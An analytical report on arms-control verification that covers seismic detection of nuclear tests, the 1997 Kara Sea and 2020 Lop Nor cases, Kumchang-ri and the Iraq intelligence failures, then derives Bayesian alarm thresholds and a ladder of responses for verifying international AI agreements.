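The CTBTO's network can identify nuclear explosions with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, equated magnitude 3 with a yield of about 50 tonnes if the surrounding rock absorbs the full force of the blast. If yield rises about tenfold with each unit of magnitude, 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 4. Kitov found that the official bulletin for the region around Lop Nor, China's test site, begins to miss events below roughly that magnitude.

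A verifier who wants to catch smaller tests has to examine many more earthquakes. The number *N* of earthquakes with a magnitude of at least *M* roughly follows the Gutenberg–Richter law:

$$\log_{10}N=a-bM$$

The constant *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1. Lowering the threshold from magnitude 4 to magnitude 3 therefore adds about nine earthquakes for every one already on the list, as well as mine blasts.

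Kitov searched three days of recordings from June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of past events nearby. He allowed up to one detection a minute at each station, then kept only the detections that were consistent with a common source. He found 30 events in an area where the official bulletin listed one. Two-thirds of them occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry. Analysts would still have to confirm that they were real.

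Ten events a day is about 3,650 a year. A classifier that misclassified 1% of them as nuclear tests would raise about 37 false alarms a year in this region alone. The same classifier would raise about two a year if applied to the official bulletin, which lists roughly 220 events a year for a larger area.

The number of events identified also depends on the rule for combining detections. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) compares a strict rule with a looser one on five days when the official bulletin listed no events in the area studied. Automatic processing identified an average of 28 events a day under the strict rule and 198 under the looser one.

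### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

Early on 16 August 1997, a tremor with a magnitude of about 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic territory where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons underground until 1990. A prototype data centre for the treaty, in Arlington, Virginia, located it automatically within about an hour. Experts there reviewed the data a few days later and placed the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, very close to the automatic location.

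CIA analysts nevertheless told senior officials at first that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. They also believed that Russia was probably carrying out weapons-related tests on the island that month, and a panel of experts later agreed on that point. US officials asked Russia whether it had secretly broken its promise not to test.

The Washington Times made the suspicion public on 28 August. The US government then said that it knew of an event with "explosive characteristics" near the test range but had reached no conclusions, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia denied testing a weapon and demanded an apology, and its atomic energy minister called the event an ordinary earthquake. Russia was right about the cause, but a ministry spokesman told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that the event had measured only 1 to 2 on the Richter scale. That figure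 was far below the seismologists' estimates and would not have reassured anyone who checked it.

### Finding the source beneath the Kara Sea

By then, seismologists had strong evidence that the tremor had not come from the test site. Ringdal (1997), at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, placed it at least 100 km away. Richards and Kim found that the whole area within the margin of error was offshore, whichever model of the Earth's structure they used. The sea there is about 400 metres deep. A test beneath the seabed would have needed a vast drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.

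The treaty network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. Seismologists instead used an open research station in northern Finland, which had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya in 1990. The delay between P and S waves was about eight seconds longer for the 1997 tremor, so its source was about 80 km farther from the station than the 1990 test. Its P waves were weak compared with its S waves, as in an earthquake. An aftershock followed about four hours later, which Richards and Kim would not have expected to detect after a small nuclear explosion there.

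The delay at a single station gives the distance to the source but not its direction. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a US technical report, added recordings from a second open station and confirmed that the source was under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site.

The US government took longer to reach a common view. Nilsen (1997) reported on 19 September that a classified Air Force study had concluded the event was most likely a small earthquake about 130 km from the test site. Later that month, officials at other agencies were still calling it "unresolved". The government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). RFE/RL reported that the expert panel concluded the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated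 to the work at the test site, but did not rule out a conventional explosion.

The activity at the test site probably made the first interpretation more persuasive. An analyst who believed Russia was preparing an experiment had good reason to look closely at any tremor nearby. But once the tremor's source was located under the sea, more than 100 km away, the activity on land was no longer evidence about its cause.

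The delay also affected the debate over the treaty. President Clinton sent it to the Senate on 23 September, while officials still disagreed about the event. Some critics cited the dispute as a reason to doubt that anyone could verify a test ban. Richards and Kim drew the opposite conclusion, because seismologists had located and identified a tremor of magnitude 3.5 without their best station. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German policy institute SWP, lists doubts about verification in China and Russia among the reasons given.

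### The allegation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had voiced concern about Chinese testing before but had never directly accused China of violating its test-ban obligations.

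The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that its stations had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that US testing would resume.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 9:18 GMT, from a source about 720 km away. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

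Floyd said in a second statement that day that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear test, so the data could not show what had caused them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, wrote that it was unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the events earlier. The two statements are compatible, because a station can record a signal that is too weak to classify. But anyone who read the first statement as evidence that nothing had happened would have overestimated what the network can rule out.

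### How much one station can show

NORSAR examined the signal independently and said on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which is consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording. NORSAR estimated that an explosion without decoupling would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes.

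The location is uncertain too. The coordinates Floyd gave are more than 100 km from the test site, according to Osugi, and about 60 km from each other. If accurate, they would be evidence against a test at the site, but NORSAR said that one station could not determine the exact position. At a distance of 720 km, a 5-degree error in the measured direction of the waves would move the estimated source by about 60 km.

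Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) noted that a pair of tremors could come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it left, or from two earthquakes. A collapse would have to occur at nearly the same place as the explosion, but the tremors' coordinates are too imprecise to test this.

| Evidence | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nor, 2020 |
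|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | About 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Recordings | Several stations | One station with a usable signal |
| Location | Under the sea, over 100 km from the test site | Uncertain |
| P waves relative to S waves | Weak, as in an earthquake | Strong, as in an explosion or some earthquakes |
| Independent assessment | Earthquake | Cause unknown |

A stronger tremor near Lop Nor on 27 February 2022 was much easier to interpret. It had a magnitude of 4.8, so its waves were roughly 100 times larger than those of the 2020 tremor. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings of it with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that the tremor looked more like the earthquakes.

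The 2020 signal can be real evidence of an explosion and still leave a nuclear test unlikely. Suppose, using invented rates, that 90% of small tests and 5% of small earthquakes and mine blasts would produce strong P waves at a single distant station. The signal would then have a likelihood ratio of 18. If one of the 3,650 events in a year were a test, the signal would raise the probability that a particular event was the test from 0.03% to about 0.5%. If the odds were already 1 to 20 because of other intelligence, the signal would raise the probability from about 5% to 47%. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had such intelligence.

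### Decoupling and the size of the alleged test

Decoupling makes the allegation harder to check because it can explain why the signal was so weak. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. By that estimate, a signal that looks like a 10-tonne explosion could come from a test of 200 to 400 tonnes, but it could also come from a small earthquake.

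SWP uses this calculation to argue that a nuclear explosion probably took place, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller than 200 tonnes. The argument is partly circular, because the yield reaches 200 tonnes only if the tremor was a decoupled explosion, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. SWP also places the source beneath the test site and says that the signal matches neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mine blast. Both claims are more definite than the findings of the CTBTO and NORSAR. SWP acknowledged in August 2026 that the evidence was inconclusive.

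CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite images that proved or disproved the allegation. It also found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake in US records for the same day, but that earthquake was about 200 km from the test site and more than an hour after the disputed tremor.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. Recordings of a known explosion could help seismologists learn what to look for, but they cannot recover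 detail that the station in Kazakhstan did not capture in 2020.

### Open recordings and outside experts

In 1997, open seismic recordings helped outside experts correct the mistaken suspicion that the Kara Sea event was a nuclear test. More than 10,000 seismic stations around the world were already collecting data for earthquake research, and governments did not control all of it. According to a Federation of American Scientists account, there was a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that the event was a small earthquake.

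Many independent researchers still could not obtain the treaty network's own recordings. The Pentagon had given the director of the data centre in Arlington permission to present them at a research meeting on 25 September, but the permission was then withdrawn. Richards and Kim thought bureaucratic concerns were probably responsible. Sharing the data earlier might have shortened the dispute, since the information needed to identify the event already existed.

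Outside review had a different effect in 2026. NORSAR checked the US claim within two days of Yeaw's speech and showed that he was more confident than the public seismic evidence justified. It also confirmed a signal with some features of an explosion, so China could not dismiss the allegation as pure invention. But without a second good recording, more experts studying the same signal would probably not reach a firm conclusion.

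Recordings from closer stations in China might help, if they exist and China released them. Scientific contact with China has become riskier. In *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*, Valerio and McCarthy (2026) reported that supporters of the American seismologist Youlin Chen and a US senator said China had detained him on spying charges since November 2024.

The treaty also allows a state to ask another to explain a suspicious event, or to request an on-site inspection, in which inspectors could look for physical evidence near the suspected source. The CTBTO cannot use either procedure until the treaty enters into force, and even then the member states would make the final judgement about what happened.

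## Kumchang-ri and Iraq: what wrong judgments cost

A year after US officials suspected that an earthquake beneath the Kara Sea was a Russian nuclear test, they suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear plant underground. Distant sensors could not settle this case, and American inspectors took nine months to reach the tunnels, which were empty. Before 1991, inspectors and intelligence agencies had made the opposite error in Iraq by missing a large effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Fear of repeating that error contributed to a far more harmful false alarm in 2002.

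### Suspicion at Kumchang-ri

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze plutonium production at its Yongbyon nuclear centre and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and, until they were ready, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. With inspectors at Yongbyon, US intelligence agencies began to look for secret sites elsewhere in the country. Froscher, a former CIA analyst, describes this in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019) as harder than watching a known site, and warns that people who firmly believe in hidden activity are likely to think they have found some even if none exists.

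The director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. In 1998 the agency decided that an excavation at Kumchang-ri concealed a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. Analysts had watched workers dig tunnels and pour concrete there, and had searched for air shafts and cooling ponds. According to the Arms Control Wonk post *David Sanger* (2005), the former US negotiator Charles Pritchard recalled DIA's view that "there was no other explanation". Other agencies were more sceptical but had no better explanation.

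That was weak evidence in a country with so many tunnels. Drawing on many visits, Quinones wrote in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea relied heavily on underground facilities for various purposes. If most large tunnels have nothing to do with nuclear work, finding another one raises the probability of a secret reactor only slightly.

The New York Times reported the suspicion on 17 August 1998 (Nautilus Institute, *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998*, 1998). Pritchard said it came out "before we were ready". Quinones, the State Department's former desk officer for North Korea, argued that intelligence officials had leaked it to influence policy. Two weeks after the story appeared, North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. Congress threatened to stop paying for the 1994 agreement, and the Clinton administration demanded access to the site.

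### Nine months, and a disputed price

North Korea at first said that the site was a food store and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. In February 1999 it asked for a million tons of grain instead, according to Higgins's chronology in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. The two governments reached a deal on 16 March, seven months after the leak, and a team of 14 Americans entered the site on 20 May.

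The team spent two days underground, measuring and filming the tunnels at its own pace. The official statement in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) described almost all of them as bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. On 25 June, the US government announced that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that its size and layout made it unsuitable for the type of reactor at Yongbyon, as FAS's *Kumchangni* reports. Inspectors returned in May 2000 and found the tunnels still unfinished and empty, according to the US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

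What the United States paid for access is harder to establish because the Clinton administration denied paying anything. GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a pilot project announced alongside the access deal. The project provided 100,000 tons of food and 1,000 tons of seed potatoes, and two US agencies and a group of charities budgeted a combined $27.4 million for it. Because negotiators signed the project agreement only in April, farmers planted the potatoes five to six weeks late. Bad weather followed, and the harvest was about 3,000 tons instead of the 8,400 to 12,600 suggested by a midsummer assessment.

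Three days before the inspection began, the United States announced another 400,000 tons of food, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. With the food from the pilot project, the total was 500,000 tons, the same amount that North Korea received for access according to a Congressional Research Service account cited by GAO. The Arms Control Association had reported during the negotiations that officials called the food humanitarian in public but linked it to access in private.

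Other accounts put the food aid at 600,000 tons, the US total for 1999. NTI values this at about $300 million, which would equal North Korea's original cash demand. That looks high, since GAO valued all US food aid to the country since 1995 at nearly $400 million. North Korea would probably have received much of the food without the inspection, since the United States had given it 500,000 tons in 1998, during a famine.

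Even a modest payment could set a bad precedent. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, supported the inspection but feared that other states would start charging for complying with agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). In *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea*, William Perry (1999), President Clinton's envoy, similarly rejected buying North Korean concessions in general, warning that such payments would encourage blackmail there and elsewhere.

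### A strained agreement that survived

*Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999) says the 1994 agreement had "begun to unravel" by the end of 1998. Kumchang-ri was one reason, but North Korea had also launched a missile and sent submarines into South Korean waters, and the American-led group supplying the fuel oil had fallen behind on deliveries.

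The inspection relieved some of the strain. It helped the administration meet conditions Congress had placed on funding, and Acronym Institute's *Improved Climate Holds in US-North Korea Nuclear Diplomacy* judged that the access deal had repaired the agreement. Perry thought the agreement had made the inspection possible by giving the two governments a basis for discussing the site. Without the agreement, the United States would have had the same suspicion and fewer ways to resolve it.

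The empty tunnels did not convince sceptics, who pointed to satellite images of extra vehicles and people before the visit and said North Korea might have removed equipment. The State Department replied that construction had not yet reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive, but it remained suspicious about the site's purpose. FAS notes that the site could later have housed a nuclear plant with substantial changes. Pritchard said that a 2003 review confirmed the site was not nuclear, although it was a sensitive defence facility of some unknown kind.

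### The programme that inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq began a formal effort to enrich uranium soon after its war with Iran started in 1980. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Iraq tried several methods, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. By 1990 it had built four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help and imported carbon-fibre rotors, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US president on intelligence failures.

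US agencies knew little of this. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. They learned after the 1991 Gulf War that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". The IAEA had not detected it either. Its inspectors concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared, and they could not learn what Iraq was doing elsewhere from even a correct account of that material.

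Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts give Iraq a 30% chance of having a secret programme, and that their search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find only 20% of such programmes, finding nothing lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7}\approx 26\%$$

If it would find 90% of them, the probability falls to about 4%. In 1990 the agencies could not measure how often they would detect an organised effort to hide, and they gave too much weight to having found nothing.

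Only the war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait exposed and halted the programme. Bombing hit nearly all the key nuclear facilities, and inspectors entered afterwards with much wider powers. In the summer of 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to a large pre-war programme. Iraq gave a fuller account only after Hussein Kamil, the official who had ordered documents hidden, defected in 1995. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the failure to detect the programme might have allowed it to build a nuclear bomb.

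### Stronger safeguards and a new crisis

The discovery "stunned" the IAEA, Froscher writes, and made it much more alert to secret work. This was evident in 1992, when inspectors first visited Yongbyon in North Korea. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. American experts helped the IAEA analyse the inspectors' samples, and the results did not match the declaration. The United States also supplied images of what looked like camouflaged waste sites, where further samples might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

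The IAEA formally requested special inspections of those sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Martin writes that the dispute nearly led to a military confrontation in June 1994, before negotiations produced the Agreed Framework. Unlike the later alarm over Kumchang-ri, the IAEA's was based on physical evidence, and it led to a far more dangerous dispute.

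In 1997 the agency's governing board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and give inspectors access to more places.

### Aluminium tubes in 2001 and 2002

In March 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded they were probably for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

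Army analysts, whom other agencies regarded as the experts on conventional weapons, mistakenly said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence. In October 2002 most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and cited the tubes as "compelling evidence". The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with both judgments. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted the overall conclusion because of other purchases and activity.

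The CIA told senior officials about the disagreement, but stressed that every agency thought the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That addresses only half of the likelihood ratio, which also depends on how likely Iraq was to order the tubes if it had no centrifuge programme. A country with a secret programme might well order such tubes, but so might a country that made rockets of exactly that size, as Iraq was known to do. The order was therefore weak evidence of a centrifuge programme.

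After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. It judged that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. Iraq had demanded surprisingly precise manufacturing for a simple rocket, which the group attributed largely to bureaucracy. Engineers under pressure to make the rockets more accurate had tightened the specifications without studying why they were inaccurate, and some wanted to look effective to their superiors. An odd purchase can therefore have an innocent explanation that outside analysts could hardly have guessed.

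Iraq had violated some of its obligations. It had deployed missiles that exceeded UN range limits, and its attempts to buy the tubes broke sanctions even if it wanted them for rockets. The tubes were good evidence of illegal purchasing, which is a much less serious violation than building a bomb.

### How the miss encouraged the false alarm

US officials later acknowledged that analysts in 2002 had worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a programme and then obstructed inspectors for years. The WMD Commission did not fault the agencies for starting with suspicion, but it criticised them for letting it become a presumption that Iraq had banned weapons, so that analysts in effect required proof that it did not.

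They then interpreted contrary evidence as further deception. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA described this as a probable cover story. Iraq would have denied a nuclear purpose whether or not it had one, so its denial was weak evidence against a programme and no evidence for one. The CIA also attributed the shortage of information partly to successful concealment, although information would also have been scarce if there had been nothing to find.

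Iraq's record justified starting with a higher probability that it was cheating. But analysts also read each ambiguous item as incriminating because of that record, so they counted the same history more than once.

Some of the supporting reports were not independent either. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The president's daily intelligence briefings kept returning to the same subject, which made the claims seem increasingly well confirmed even when the reports came from the same source.

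### What inspectors were finding in 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after nearly four years away. Two months later, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If Iraq kept cooperating, the IAEA could "within the next few months" give credible assurance that no such programme existed, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003).

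On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme. There was also no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. Dawn reported that the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections by then, and that the documents behind the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger were not authentic.

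A separate UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February. Its inspectors arrived without notice, almost always got in promptly, and saw no convincing sign that Iraq had known they were coming, according to a UN report published by Scoop.

These negative findings deserved more weight than the lack of findings in 1990, because inspectors could now enter the buildings that intelligence agencies suspected and had a much better chance of finding a large programme. They could not rule out a small, well-hidden one, which is why ElBaradei had asked for more time. The US-led invasion began less than two weeks after the March briefing.

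### Political reasons to exaggerate or discount an alarm

The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argued that the Bush administration had presented the evidence on the tubes selectively because it needed support for a war. Polls in September 2002 suggested that neither Congress nor the public found the case convincing yet, and a nuclear threat frightened people more than other weapons did. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' assessments. Both can be true, because leaders can exaggerate an assessment that analysts reached honestly. The Arms Control Association noted that the commission's report covered the intelligence failure but not the policy failure.

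Leaders may also prefer not to hear an alarm. The CIA warned in 1984 that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon could produce plutonium for weapons. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, and many officials hoped this had solved the problem. North Korea then missed two deadlines for accepting inspections, the second in December 1988, while Washington was focused on the Soviet bloc. Froscher quotes a former official who blamed policymakers' reluctance to face a problem with no easy solution.

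A former US analyst thought North Korea had prolonged the dispute over Kumchang-ri because American anxiety was useful to it. A government with nothing to hide may therefore delay an inspection to bargain, which makes delay a less reliable sign of guilt.

### The political costs

The costs in these cases fell on different people, and some were much easier to reverse than others:

| Cost | Who bears it | Can anyone reverse it? |
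|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic damage | Both governments, and the agreement between them | Often, if an inspection settles the question |
| Exposed secrets | The inspected state, and an accuser that reveals its evidence | No |
| Lost credibility | The accuser, and anyone who relies on its later warnings | Slowly |
| War | Mainly people in the accused state | No |
| An undetected weapons programme | Neighbours and other parties to the agreement | Only if someone finds it in time |

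Within months of the invasion of Iraq, lost credibility made it harder for the United States to persuade North Korea's neighbours that the country had a secret uranium enrichment programme, separate from the frozen plutonium plant. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Crying Wolf on Iraqi WMD Costs US Credibility on North Korea*, reported that China questioned the claim openly and South Korean officials did so quietly. Some of these doubters may have had other reasons to disagree with Washington, but Iraq gave them an excuse. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Déjà-Vu All Over Again*, a senior Chinese diplomat said that the American evidence had not convinced China.

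The distrust was still evident in 2005, when reports questioned American claims that North Korea had sold uranium to Libya and a South Korean newspaper called the affair "Another Intelligence Fiasco" (Los Angeles Times, 2005). In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The warning about enrichment had been broadly right, although the plant does not show how far the work had progressed by 2002.

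An accuser can try to rebuild trust by showing its evidence. Wolfsthal urged the United States to share more with South Korea, Japan and even China, while accepting that North Korea might learn how it collected its intelligence. Inspections also expose the inspected country's secrets. At Kumchang-ri, North Korea let a hostile government measure and film a military site that turned out to have no nuclear purpose.

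The Iraq war, which began in 2003, was by far the worst consequence. It killed more than 4,000 American troops and, by most counts, well over 100,000 Iraqis. The mistaken intelligence was only one of its causes, and a more accurate estimate might not have prevented it. A false alarm in Korea could have been even worse, because a war there would have killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to Perry's review.

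A correct alarm can also do harm if the response is poor. In October 2002 US officials confronted North Korea over enrichment, and in November the American-led group stopped the fuel oil shipments. Within weeks North Korea restarted Yongbyon, where plutonium production had been frozen for eight years. Perry had warned in 1999 that this was its quickest and surest way to get nuclear weapons. Joel Wit, who had visited North Korea to check compliance with the 1994 agreement, argues in the book *Fallout* that the United States did not have to abandon it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Froscher thinks the agreement was already in trouble, mainly because of North Korea's belligerence. By June 2003 North Korea had extracted enough plutonium for four or five weapons, and it conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

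## Setting alarm thresholds from base rates and costs

A mistaken suspicion led to an inspection of empty tunnels in North Korea, and another contributed to a war in Iraq. An inspection does far less harm than a war or even a public accusation, so a verifier can reasonably order an inspection on weaker evidence. There is little research on AI agreements about how much weaker that evidence can be. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation and leave the response open. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, but don't specify how strong the evidence should be for each. Decision theory provides a rule for setting these thresholds, based on how likely a violation was beforehand and how much harm each kind of error would do.

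### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Let *p* be the probability, before any signal, that an operator is breaking the agreement. If the verifier knows nothing specific about the operator, *p* is the base rate. A signal with a likelihood ratio of Λ multiplies the odds of violation, *p*/(1 − *p*), by Λ. Let *q* be the resulting probability of violation.

Suppose that acting against a compliant operator costs *C<sub>F</sub>*, and failing to act against a violator costs *C<sub>M</sub>*. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C<sub>F</sub>* and waiting has an expected cost of *qC<sub>M</sub>*. Acting is cheaper when

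$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The left side is Λ*p*/(1 − *p*), so the verifier should act when

$$\Lambda>\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the first fraction is 999. If a needless inspection costs a hundredth as much as a missed violation, the verifier should inspect when the likelihood ratio is above about 10. If a false public accusation costs as much as a miss, the verifier should accuse only when the ratio is above 999. These thresholds correspond to a probability of violation, given the evidence, of about 1% for an inspection and 50% for an accusation.

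If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is well calibrated, the inspection threshold at this base rate would be a score of about 0.91, compared with 0.999 for an accusation.

*C<sub>M</sub>* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If inspectors would arrive too late in half of all cases, *C<sub>M</sub>* halves and the inspection threshold doubles to 20. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the operator has trained and copied the model.

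The threshold also has to change when the costs or the base rate do. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes HIV tests whose thresholds were originally set for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. Doctors then used the same thresholds to diagnose people, although telling a healthy person that they may have HIV is a much more serious error. Doctors also used the same thresholds for groups with very different infection rates. A verifier would make the same mistake if it used its threshold for rechecking as its threshold for making an accusation.

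### One alarm, two alarms

One alarm from the detector in the earlier example (95% detection, 1% false alarms per facility-week) has a likelihood ratio of 95, so it raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to about 9%. That is enough to justify an inspection, which requires 1%, but not an accusation, which requires 50%. The ratio of 95 is an average over all alarms, and a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it.

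A second alarm from an equally good, independent detector raises the ratio to 9,025 and the probability to about 90%, which is enough for an accusation under these costs. But the two detectors may share causes of error. A large batch of documents that a server processes overnight could look like training both to the chip's own counters and to the building's power meter. The table shows what happens if some of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second one too:

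| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of both alarms | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,025 | 90% |
| 1% | About 4,560 | 82% |
| 10% | About 835 | 46% |
| 50% | About 180 | 15% |

If more than about 8% of false alarms have a common cause, two alarms no longer justify an accusation. The verifier would need to run both detectors on a wide range of lawful work and count how often both raise an alarm, because testing each one separately would not reveal false alarms they share.

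Two detectors that fail for different reasons are therefore more useful than two similar ones. An overnight batch job might set off every power sensor in the building, but replaying its inputs and outputs could confirm that it was lawful. Replays can also produce false alarms, for example when a software version is logged wrongly, but these have little to do with power. The IAEA combines evidence on the same principle. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what a state reports, what its own inspectors find, and other information such as news, trade data and tips from other states.

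If a second detector stays silent after the first has raised an alarm, the probability of violation falls from 9% to about 0.5%, below the inspection threshold, because silence is about 20 times less likely under violation (5%) than under compliance (99%). This is valid only if the second detector would catch 95% of the violations that set off the first. It might not, since a disguise designed to defeat one power sensor might well defeat another.

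Extra detectors also have to cover the routes a violator might use. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the detection rate of the whole system is roughly the rate on that route. For example, putting ten sensors on declared chips does not help find an undeclared data centre.

### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues rank responses to ambiguous evidence by increasing cost: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and a partial penalty. The list below adds an earlier step, a recheck that does not involve the operator. Its costs are invented, and *p* is again 1 in 1,000.

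| Response | Cost if needless, as a share of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck with another detector | 1/10,000 | 0.1 |
| Private query to the operator's government | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Request for logs or a replay | 1/300 | 3 |
| Inspection | 1/100 | 10 |
| Public accusation | 1 | 999 |

A threshold of 1 or less means the response is worthwhile even without an alarm, so the verifier can recheck chips at random and ask questions routinely. Routine questions also don't imply suspicion.

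Governments need a way to ask those questions privately. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguities as they arise. The United States and China could perhaps use the channel for AI incidents that ABC News reported in September, although neither government has proposed this. Requests for data can also start small. A replay in a secure facility might reveal only whether the operator passed, and the two sides could agree to release more if the result was unclear.

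The rule compares each response with doing nothing, and by that test a single alarm justifies an inspection. But the verifier can avoid many needless inspections by trying the cheaper steps first. Take the earlier example of 190 facilities with ten violating facility-weeks in a year. Suppose that a recheck clears 80% of the compliant cases that reach it, a query 50%, a data request 80%, and an inspection 95%, and that each step wrongly clears 5% of the violations that reach it.

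| Response | Compliant cases that reach it each year | Violations that reach it | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Query | 20 | 9.0 | 31% |
| Data request | 10 | 8.6 | 46% |
| Inspection | 2 | 8.1 | 80% |
| Accusation | 0.1 | 7.7 | 99% |

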